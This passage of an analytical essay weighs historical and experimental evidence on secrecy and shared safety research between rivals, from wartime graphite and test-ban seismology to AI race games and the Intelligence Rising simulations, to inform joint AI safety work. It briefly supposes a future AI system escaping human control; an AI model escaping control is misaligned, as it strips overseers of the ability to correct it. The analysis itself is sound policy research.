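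That something was boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can ruin graphite for a reactor. It also escapes when graphite burns, so Bothe could not find it in the ash. (The Americans made the same test in the same month, and the missing boron puzzled them too.) Park and colleagues have recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data:

| Graphite | Absorption as measured, in millibarns | Absorption, recalculated | Impurities, in boron-equivalent parts per million |
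|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, the best German grade | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| National Carbon AGX, an ordinary American grade | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, from a purer coke | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| National Carbon AGOT, made for the Chicago reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | | 3.2 | 0 |

The measured figures are all too high because both countries' physicists worked out absorption from how far neutrons spread through the graphite, with the formula

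absorption = 1 / (3 × N² × S × L²).

*N* is the number of atoms in a given volume, *L* is the distance the neutrons spread, and *S* measures how often carbon atoms deflect them. Both teams took *S* to be about 4 barns, but it is 4.93. Even after correcting for this, the German graphite was still much less pure than anything the Americans considered using.

Park and colleagues argue that the German army rejected graphite because nobody in Germany could make purer carbon in practice. The usual account is that Bothe blundered and Szilard's silence left the error uncorrected. Werner Heisenberg, the best known of the German physicists, blamed Bothe's measurement in a 1967 interview, and many writers have followed him. But Wilhelm Hanle had found the boron by April 1941, and the army's reviewers knew about it when they rejected graphite ten months later. Imports of American petroleum coke, the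 best raw material, had stopped in January 1940, and the German steel industry was desperate for whatever coke there was. The Americans succeeded because they found an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania and had the authority to take over a manufacturer's production.

Fermi's number would not have been entirely new to the Germans either, since Heisenberg had predicted 3 millibarns from theory. But a measurement would surely have been more convincing than a prediction, and it would have reached Germany before Bothe's test and the worst of the shortages. A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. The silence may therefore have delayed the Germans somewhat, but it is unlikely to have kept them from building a bomb.

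Germany's own secrecy made things worse. The army circulated reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never heard directly about Hanle's finding on boron.

At best, withholding the graphite result slowed a rival that was already in the race. It did not slow the Americans, who could not tell that it had worked. It also depended on every physicist with a similar result keeping quiet. In 1939, Frédéric Joliot, in Paris, had refused Szilard's request to withhold his results and published evidence that a chain reaction was possible. German physicists proposed a "uranium machine" to their government that April.

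A halt in publication can also reveal secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet bomb program.

The graphite secret also concerned how to build something, and nobody would have been safer if Bothe had known how few neutrons carbon absorbs. The case is a decent argument for keeping a capability from an enemy in wartime, especially one that the enemy would struggle to discover alone. A warning about a danger that both sides face, such as a bomb igniting the atmosphere, is different because each side has a reason to want the other to have it.

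### What a few cases can prove

These cases are few, and they overlap. Fear of a German bomb led directly to the bomb that Washington and Moscow then failed to control, and the same two governments were the rivals in the biological case. Zaidi and Dafoe treat even their own well-documented episode as a single observation, whose outcome one large shock could have changed. They recommend studying how people formed beliefs and made decisions rather than how events turned out. On that approach, the best-supported finding is that Groves's control of information stopped his own government from hearing better estimates than his. The evidence that secrecy misled rivals about each other's intentions is weaker.

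Hostility also came before the secrecy in every case. Germany and its enemies were at war, and the Soviet Union and the West had distrusted each other for decades. Hostility makes states both hide their research and race, so secrecy and races would often occur together even if secrecy had no effect on racing.

British scientists had joined the Manhattan Project, but an American law of August 1946 cut Britain off from further atomic secrets. Britain resented this and built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The secrecy led to duplicated work, but the two allies did not arm against each other. This suggests that secrecy leads to an arms race only when there is also enmity, though the example covers only one pair of countries, and they faced a common enemy.

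The choice of cases probably also makes secrecy look worse than it is. If a government hid a discovery so well that no rival thought of competing, there was no race for historians to study. Historians' understanding of the rival state can also change when new documents appear. The story of Bothe's mistake circulated for decades before Park and colleagues checked it against the German reports, and nobody outside Russia can yet check accounts of the decision to expand the biological programme in the same way.

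## Historical cases of shared safety research between rivals

Rivals also studied nuclear dangers together, even during the Cold War. If working ties between rivals make later agreements easier, these contacts should have helped. Some did, but they all began after both sides had nuclear weapons.

The first regular contacts were the Pugwash meetings, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from East and West met in July 1957, eight years after the Soviet Union acquired the bomb. Joseph Rotblat, who had quit the Manhattan Project, helped organise them. The participants came as individuals, so a physicist who knew a minister could try out an idea without committing a government. They exchanged arguments more than data.

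### An agreement based on one explosion

The first official joint study came a year later. Fallout had worried the public since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. By 1957 the American and Soviet governments were discussing a halt to nuclear tests, but the United States wanted a way to detect violations before signing, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. Khrushchev objected that experts could not settle a political question, but he agreed to the talks in May 1958. Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva that summer at what became known as the Conference of Experts.

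The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea. Underground explosions were harder because the experts had only seismic waves to work with, and a monitoring system had to tell an explosion from an earthquake. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report that the experts had data from only one test, an American one of 1.7 kilotons. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. The Americans calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events as small as one kiloton. William Penney, who led the British, suggested 160 to 170, which he thought could identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on his plan but did not settle who could order an inspection when the instrument readings were inconclusive.

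The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate on the basis of the experts' report and to stop American tests for a year. All three nuclear powers first rushed through a large series of tests, but they had stopped by early November, and none of them tested again until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. No other joint study in this history had such a quick effect. But the American and Soviet leaders were already leaning toward a halt. The Soviet Union had announced a conditional one in March, nine days after finishing a major series.

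The experts' agreement lasted little more than four months. In January 1959 the Americans reported that new underground tests showed detection to be much harder than the experts had thought. The Soviet side refused for months to consider the new data, and then sent scientists to Geneva in November to discuss it. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, uses the transcripts to show what went wrong. Both teams wanted to know how strong a seismic signal a bomb of a given size produces. From the same five explosions they drew different lines, where *M* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons:

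American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + 2/3 × log Y

The last two columns of the table use formulas that seismologists reported in 1981 and 1992, when they had far more tests to work from. (Magnitude scales differ slightly, so the comparison is rough.)

| Yield | American line, 1959 | Soviet line, 1959 | Nevada, later formula | Main Soviet site, later formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 | 4.45 |
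| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

The two 1959 lines almost meet at 20 kilotons, close to the size of the largest test. They are furthest apart at one kiloton, and this gap mattered greatly for a ban. On the American figures, monitors would have to distinguish a one-kiloton explosion from about 25,000 earthquakes a year. The Soviet team's final figure was 3,000. For Nevada, the later formula puts a one-kiloton test halfway between the two lines. At the site the Soviet Union later developed in Kazakhstan, explosions produced stronger signals than even the Soviet team had predicted.

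Each side had an arguable case. The Soviet scientists wanted to leave out readings from stations 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, where the waves arrive weakly, while the Americans wanted to use all the readings. The Americans also presented a theory that exploding a bomb in a large cavity would make its signal up to 300 times weaker. The physicists Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban, and Hans Bethe, who supported one, both defended the theory. Bethe later recalled that the Russians seemed stunned, because it implied that they might cheat on a massive scale.

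Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. He found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had orders to stress disagreement. This is worse for the *shared picture* step than if one side had lied, because honest experts examined the same data together and still split along national lines. They did not form anything like the epistemic community that Haas describes.

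The 1958 report had also become an obstacle. The Soviet delegation treated it as binding because reopening it threatened the treaty, while the Americans treated it as a first estimate. When rivals reach joint conclusions early, with little evidence, they should probably also agree on how to revise them.

Rivals also need a way to trust each other's data. In March 1960 the Soviet Union set off 660 tons of TNT underground and reported a signal as strong as that of a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Latter said he did not accept the report, because the Soviets had given no confirming details. By modern estimates, it was about right.

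The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 pushed both governments towards a deal. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not the underground tests that the experts had disagreed about. The joint research therefore helped determine what the treaty could cover, though it took a crisis to get the treaty signed. Much less fallout entered the air afterwards, but nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, but by then the political opportunity had passed.

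### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech, partly for the benefit of Soviet officials. He explained the principle without revealing the design. The Soviet Union later had similar locks, though it is unclear how much the speech influenced them.

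In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions about nuclear safety assistance to the Soviet Union, post-Soviet Russia, China and Pakistan. He explains these decisions by how complex the technology is. If it is simple, a rival's engineers can build their own version and mainly need to know that it exists and roughly what it does, which they can learn from a speech.

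Complex safety technologies depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working together and can't easily write down. Scientists need long contact with each other to pass it on. That contact may also expose weapon designs, so a government will permit it only if it has some trust in the people involved. On this account, sharing a complex safety technology requires both the wish to make a rival safer and a network of scientists who can do the work.

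In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen, and his hosts asked for help with permissive action links. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, reports that the US energy department refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. The basic idea had been public for about twenty years, so China presumably wanted help putting it into practice. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, suspected by 1994 that Russia had provided that help instead.

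Other safety features are even more closely tied to the warhead's design. Hecker and his colleagues concluded in 1994 that China relied on strict handling rules to keep its weapons safe. The weapons appeared to lack both explosives that resist accidental detonation and one-point safety, which means that a warhead will not produce a significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off at a single point. Teaching Chinese engineers to build in these features would have improved safety the most, but it was also the most dangerous help for Americans to give because it would have required discussing how warheads work.

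### Measuring each other's explosions

The next official experiment solved the problem of trusting the other side's data. In 1974 the superpowers had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but neither had ratified the treaty. They could not agree on how to check a test's size, partly because their test sites had different geology. By the later formulas in the table above, a legal 150-kiloton explosion at the main Soviet site would have a magnitude of about 6.1. Applying the Nevada formula to that signal would give a yield of about 470 kilotons. During the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

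Private scientists were the first to get instruments near the Soviet test site. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers there. At their December 1987 summit, the two governments agreed to design an official test of their methods, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988). In this Joint Verification Experiment, each country set off one nuclear explosion at its own site, in August and September 1988, while a team from the other country measured it with its own equipment.

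According to the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004), the Soviet scientists' visits caused tension among workers in Nevada, and both delegations included intelligence agents. But the teams worked well together. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Soviet side let the Americans bring their own rig to drill a hole as precisely as they wanted. The treaty came into force in 1990. It reduced suspicion more than testing, since the Nevada site was still carrying out 15 to 20 other explosions a year at the time of the experiment.

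Both Russians and Americans date the cooperation between their weapons scientists from these tests, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The contacts proved useful in a way nobody had planned when the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. Its weapons institutes ran short of money, and the US government worried about the safety of their bombs, nuclear material and experts. Hecker visited the two main Russian institutes in 1992, and the American laboratories began to work with them directly in what they called the lab-to-lab programme.

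This is the best historical evidence for the *working ties* step. People who had met to settle an argument about seismology already knew each other when a more urgent danger appeared. Hecker credits the wider American aid programme with helping Russia avoid a "nuclear security nightmare", although nobody can know what would have happened without it. Conditions were also unusually good, because Russia had just stopped being a declared enemy and needed money, and the United States was willing to pay.

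Relations between the two governments worsened despite the contacts. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, the work came to involve thousands of scientists, and in 2013 both governments sent delegations to Nevada for the experiment's 25th anniversary. Both governments were silent on the 30th anniversary in 2018, though Russian veterans wrote to Hecker that year that they still hoped for renewed cooperation. The last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic warheads expired in 2026.

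### Los Alamos and China

China's nuclear scientists began visiting American national laboratories in 1972, eight years after China's first bomb, and a Chinese delegation toured Los Alamos in 1978. Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, who had argued with Soviet seismologists in Geneva in 1959, helped reopen scientific ties with China. Relations between the American and Chinese governments were improving, and both wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

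The early exchanges dealt mostly with basic physics. From 1984 they included safeguards, the methods for measuring and tracking nuclear material, and by 1994 five Chinese specialists had completed long stays at American laboratories. According to Hecker, this small group laid the foundation of China's safeguards system. He also recalls that when he raised nuclear terrorism in 2004, his Chinese colleagues replied that it was not a problem in China. It took several visits and workshops to change their minds. This is modest evidence that contact can create a shared view of a risk, though it may take years.

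Hecker toured China's main weapons laboratory in October 1994 and recommended a programme starting with ordinary science, because he thought this was the best way to build trust. Officials in Washington limited it to nonproliferation and safeguards and put it under an interagency committee. China's weapons scientists became less involved as civilian institutes joined. The main result came in June 1998, when the two sides demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear material at an institute in Beijing.

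The programme ended within a year. In 1995 an informant had given the CIA evidence that China had details of seven American warheads, including the modern W88. A congressional committee under Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen the designs, and in March 1999 the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos. The laboratory fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist. Prosecutors later charged him with mishandling restricted data but not espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count. China broke off contact with the American laboratories.

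A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found in 1999 that China had obtained classified information by spying and had probably used it to guide its own designs rather than to copy American ones. Nobody has proved that the theft happened at Los Alamos, and Hecker gives no evidence that it happened through the joint programme. The panel also advised the government to weigh the benefits of scientific contacts before abandoning them, but Congress largely ignored this advice.

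Spying had been part of these exchanges from the start. Scoville told CIA readers in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the conclusions of the 1958 conference had implications for intelligence work. Agnew brought rock samples home from China's test site for Los Alamos to analyse, and three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 had ties to intelligence. Governments tolerated this when they wanted the cooperation. Exchanges with China were easier to criticise than those with the Russians, partly because China had more to learn. China had conducted about 45 nuclear tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 1,054 by the United States, so the Americans could work with the Russians more or less as equals.

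Later attempts to restart the programme failed over wording. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, wanted a senior American official to write that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The head of America's nuclear weapons agency tried to get this statement approved in 2005 and 2006. Officials accepted "legal", but after the Cox report they would not call the cooperation beneficial. Hecker learned that the accusations had humiliated the Chinese scientists too, because members of the public had concluded their achievements were stolen.

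Civilian cooperation on nuclear security between the United States and China survived. Before the 2008 Olympics, American and Chinese agencies improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material near the venues. In 2016 a joint training centre for nuclear security opened near Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, but NTI held unofficial talks at the centre in July 2026 (NTI, 2026).

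Cutting the laboratory ties did not stop China's weapons programme, which continued to work with Russian institutes. China built modern research facilities and now has perhaps 600 warheads, up from a few hundred. Hecker thinks the lost contacts could have helped prepare for arms control. He may be right, but he proposed and promoted the laboratory exchange programme as director of Los Alamos, and his own evidence is mixed. He cites a 2020 review by Brad Roberts of unofficial American–Chinese nuclear talks, which found that they improved understanding but did not change policy for long or reduce mistrust much.

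His account also partly supports the critics. He believes that Chinese visitors were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories organised research, and that China later reorganised its main weapons laboratory along similar lines. If so, ordinary scientific contact helped a rival in a way that rules about classified documents could not have prevented. Much of this knowledge was available from universities and published work, so a stricter laboratory programme would have made only a small difference.

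### Whether the scientists changed policy

Governments may also allow scientists to meet because they have already decided to cooperate, but in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that the contacts had an influence of their own. He uses Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers to trace how ideas from networks such as Pugwash reached Soviet leaders from Khrushchev to Gorbachev. A review in *Physics Today* calls the argument powerful and notes the book's detailed account of how Khrushchev's approach to the test ban developed.

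Evangelista explains this partly by how centralised the Soviet system was. Few scientists could reach the leader, but one who persuaded him did not have to win over a parliament or the press. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who helped to arrange the American seismometers of 1986, also advised Gorbachev. Ideas from a meeting of scientists could therefore become Soviet policy quite quickly. American scientists could speak to officials more easily, but they needed much wider support to change anything.

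The other explanation is that leaders cooperated when it suited them. Evangelista acknowledges that many observers consider the activists' influence negligible and give the Reagan administration sole credit for ending the Cold War. The timing of several agreements supports the sceptics. The nuclear powers finished large test series before they stopped in 1958. In 1994 a senior Chinese weapons scientist told Hecker that China would sign a complete test ban, but only after a few more tests. China carried out one of those tests that October, without Hecker's knowledge, while he was visiting its laboratory. It signed in 1996, when it had finished testing.

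Archives can show what a scientist told a leader and when policy changed, but not what the leader would have done without the advice. The two explanations can also be reconciled, because a leader who wants a deal still needs a workable proposal. Khrushchev and Kennedy had a proposal they could both accept for nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not for tests underground, largely because their experts had settled the technical questions only for atmospheric tests. Leaders seem to have decided when to cooperate, while earlier technical work limited what they could agree on. This suggests that working ties are useful, but less important than the argument for joint AI research implies.

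### Sharing after the weapon exists

The dates matter as much as the results to a developer or government deciding whether to start shared safety research now. The third column measures time from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 or the first Chinese one in 1964.

| Contact | Year | Years after the rival's first bomb | What had changed shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash | 1957 | 8 | Hydrogen bombs and fallout |
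| Conference of Experts | 1958 | 9 | Growing pressure to stop tests |
| American speech on weapon locks | 1962 | 13 | Cuban missile crisis |
| Joint Verification Experiment | 1988 | 39 | Gorbachev's reforms |
| American–Russian laboratory programme | 1992 | 43 | Soviet collapse |
| American–Chinese laboratory programme | 1994 | 30 | Soviet collapse, which raised fears about nuclear security |

None of these cases is an example of the *early timing* step. Bohr wanted the Americans to approach Moscow before the bomb existed, and they did not. Rivals have not tried early joint research with nuclear weapons, so the history cannot show that it prevents an arms race. It does show that later sharing could make a rivalry safer without ending the build-up. The American arsenal reached about 31,000 warheads in the mid-1960s, after the test ban, and the Soviet one eventually reached about 41,000. Both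 are now far smaller, more because of arms treaties and the end of the Cold War than because of any exchange of safety methods.

Sharing late was tolerable with nuclear weapons because having them did not by itself cause a disaster. The superpowers survived accidents and a major crisis, and they had time to put locks on their weapons and improve their seismology. Fallout did its harm gradually, so a test ban 18 years after the first test could still prevent much of it. If the first AI system capable of escaping human control does escape, rivals may have no such time to learn from the scare and share what they know.

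AI has one advantage over the bomb in that weaker models can fail in instructive ways before a dangerous one exists, and rivals could study those failures together. But the experts of 1958 planned a worldwide monitoring system based on one small nuclear explosion, and new data upset their agreement within months. Findings from today's models may apply just as poorly to stronger ones, so a single conference would be of limited use. A standing arrangement, in which both sides collect new data and revise their conclusions, would be more likely to succeed.

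Jeffrey Ding's distinction gives another reason to begin cooperating before the danger is obvious. If an important safety method is simple, a developer can publish it at the last moment and rivals can copy it, but if it depends on tacit knowledge, they will need people who have already worked together. The American and Soviet weapons scientists had about three years between their joint experiment and the Soviet collapse, and China's safeguards specialists needed most of a decade to learn their trade. If governments wait for an AI crisis before allowing such contacts, they may have nobody who can teach the methods they are willing to share.

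## Experiments and simulation games

In an experiment, unlike in the historical cases, researchers can control what the players know about a danger and about each other, and then see how much care the players take.

### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, paired them up and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 players. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half.

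Choosing Unsafe also brought a higher immediate payoff. In each round, two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The evolutionary model of Han and colleagues has the same market income and cost of care. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it took nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

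Only players who won or tied risked losing what they had earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 60% chance of losing everything earned in the race, and one who had chosen it half the time had a 30% chance. The middle columns of the table show how many units a player can expect from making the same choice throughout.

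| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Share of Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about a ninth of what two Safe players would get, yet people still chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Choosing it occasionally was sensible, because a player who did so once in nine rounds would beat a Safe rival by half a step with only a 10% risk of losing the winnings, but people chose it far more often than that.

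Both players had the same instructions and saw the same risks on the screen, but this did not make them careful, which is a problem for the simplest version of the *shared picture* step. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would take more care at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, would affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% group did choose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added that group later, with a different mix of nationalities, and the difference is not statistically significant once they control for traits such as nationality.

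The rival's last choice seems to have mattered more. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were about level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

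The claim in the paper's title has weaker support. The paper shows how often players chose Unsafe when ahead, level or behind only in a graph, but its regressions indicate the size of the differences. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step that a player was behind. That estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated pattern is reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. Stafford and colleagues' race model gives theoretical reasons to worry about a rival that is far behind, but this experiment adds only a little evidence.

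The effect of a player's position is also hard to separate from that of the player's character, because people usually get ahead in this game by choosing Unsafe. The same problem affects the finding that people who began with Unsafe chose it more often later. Early carelessness may lead to more carelessness later in a race, which would support the *early timing* step, or some people may simply prefer to go fast.

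The rules partly determined the result, because choosing Unsafe paid more in every round. The players were anonymous, could not talk to each other and stood to win a few pounds. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how careful they would have been without one. An accident hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in most race models an AI disaster hurts everyone.

### When everyone loses together

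Economists have studied such dangers with climate change in mind. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students in Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought too few, everyone lost about €15. In the basic version the group needed 150 chips, so each student had to buy about five of the expensive ones. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

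The experimenters varied what the groups knew:

| Chips needed | Loss to each student if the group falls short | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

When the threshold was uncertain, a computerised wheel set it after everyone had bought. Four of the twenty groups facing an uncertain threshold had bought enough to have some chance of escaping, though never more than 20%, and all four lost.

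Students cooperated just as well when they did not know how bad the disaster would be, but they stopped cooperating when they did not know the threshold that would trigger it. If this carries over to AI, rivals would gain more from jointly working out which capabilities are dangerous than from agreeing on how much damage a catastrophe would do. But unlike governments that disagree about whether AI could escape human control, the students had no doubt that a threshold existed and that even the smallest possible loss was worth avoiding.

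#### How much uncertainty is too much

Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), tested how precisely a group must know the threshold. In it, 500 students in 50 groups played the same game with a fixed loss of €15 and threshold ranges of different widths.

| Chips needed | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
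|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the bottom three rows, only one group in thirty had any chance, and that was 7%. (The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so exactly that they are probably the same groups, in which case they are not a replication.)

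The sudden drop between the second and third rows is what the theory predicts. Suppose that the others are buying enough to be completely safe and one student thinks about buying one expensive chip fewer. This saves €1 but gives up the €0.05 that the chip would have returned, so the student gains €0.95. It also raises the chance of disaster by one divided by the width of the range. With a width of 10, that is an extra 10% chance of losing €15, an expected cost of €1.50, so the student should buy the chip. With a width of 20 the expected cost is only €0.75, and the student does better to leave it to others. In general, full cooperation is an equilibrium only if

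width of the range ≤ loss / (price of a chip − what it returns to the buyer) = 15 / 0.95 = 15.8.

Below that line the game is a stag hunt, and above it a prisoner's dilemma.

Better shared knowledge may therefore have no effect for a long time and then suddenly have a large one. Narrowing the range from 100 to 30 saved no groups, while narrowing it from 20 to 10 saved four and gave the other six a chance. Two governments could easily learn somewhat more from a joint research programme about where the danger begins without changing their behaviour, and they might conclude that the research was useless just before it started to make a difference.

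The formula also suggests that the *shared picture* and *cheaper caution* steps work better together. Halving the net cost of an expensive chip would move the line from 15.8 to 31.6, and cooperation would then be an equilibrium even with a range of 135 to 165. A loss ten times as large would move the line to 158. Since the loss from an AI catastrophe could be extremely large compared with the sacrifice caution requires, rivals might be able to cooperate with much more uncertainty about the threshold than these students could. The experiments varied neither the price of the chips nor the average loss, so these predictions are untested.

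These games leave out the competition of an arms race. No student could win a prize by getting ahead of the others, and none wanted another student to lose. The experimenters also gave every student the same trustworthy information, which rival states cannot count on.

### Talking before playing

Players in the race experiment could not talk to each other, and communication usually increases cooperation. *Institutions and cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) combines six decades of experiments on the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. Letting players communicate raised cooperation by 0.46 standard deviations on average, across 191 comparisons from 76 studies (*Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*). An effect of that size means that the average player who can communicate is more cooperative than about 68% of players who cannot. Letting players punish each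 other had a somewhat larger average effect of 0.60 standard deviations.

The results differ a lot from one setting to another. Judging by their spread, communication would reduce cooperation in roughly one setting in five.

Communication helped more where interests conflicted more, which is encouraging for rivals. Jin and colleagues measure conflict by dividing the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection by the gap between the best and worst payoffs, so a lower ratio means more conflict. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, the ratio is (4 − 1) / (5 − 0), or 0.6. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 2 instead of 4, the ratio would fall to 0.2, and their estimate implies that the effect of communication would grow by about 0.4 standard deviations.

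An older review, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010), found that communication had a much larger effect on cooperation, 1.01 across 45 comparisons. Face-to-face discussion had an effect of 1.21, against 0.46 for written messages. This partly supports the *working ties* step, because it suggests that scientists who meet will cooperate more than scientists who only read each other's reports. Balliet found no clear difference between communicating before a repeated game and communicating during it, so this evidence does not favour an early start.

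The threshold games give reason not to expect too much from communication. Students in every version exchanged proposals and pledges. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, the average group pledged about 158 chips but bought only 77. In a follow-up questionnaire, students said they made proposals to get others to contribute. Their messages were only numbers on a screen, so a real discussion might have worked better. But a negotiator who wants the other side to slow down has the same reason to promise more than their own government will deliver.

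### Intelligence Rising

Simulation games are less controlled than experiments but let players try almost anything. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually eight to twelve people played, in teams representing the United States, China and two technology companies. In each turn, which covered two years, every team chose two policy actions and divided its research effort, in secret if it liked. The teams were working towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deployed such a system, a dice roll decided whether it was safe.

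Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the final system jointly, but they do not count how often players cooperated. After an agreement, the person running the game asked each party privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity defected. Cheating was easier if the players had put little effort into verification.

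More limited forms of cooperation were more common and came earlier. By the middle of a game, American companies had often set up a joint body for AI safety or a partnership with their government. The two states tended to hold talks at the end, and under time pressure they usually failed to agree on terms. In almost every game, at least one team argued for safety. But no team ever delayed deploying its final system because of safety concerns, although the facilitator almost always offered this choice.

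The facilitators thought the best outcomes came from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and then agreeing on a treaty with strong verification. Doubt about how far each side's safety research had got made the final turns less stable. Some teams had kept their findings private, and others had no time to adapt a published method to a system it was not designed for. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that coordination on safety research could not wait until the last moment.

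Some of what the facilitators saw counts against the argument. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. Secrecy did not protect a lead either, because teams stole each other's models or methods in many games. More worryingly, even games with strong safety work frequently ended in failure because the state that was behind started a conflict. It feared living permanently under its rival's values, and a reliable AI system in the rival's hands did not reduce that fear. The facilitators came to think that states also need an agreement guaranteeing each other's independence.

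The weight this deserves is debatable. Three people helped design the game, ran it, judged the outcome of the players' actions and wrote down their impressions. They had filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so slow governments predictably did badly. Players were mostly in Britain, the United States and other Western countries, and many already worked on AI or were training to. Their portrayal of China as careful and consistent showed what they thought of China, and Chinese officials might act quite differently.

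Still, the games can reveal moves that a simple experiment rules out. A player in the online race can only go faster or slower, but the losing side in Intelligence Rising could steal the leader's work or attack the leader, and quite often did.

### Testing early joint research directly

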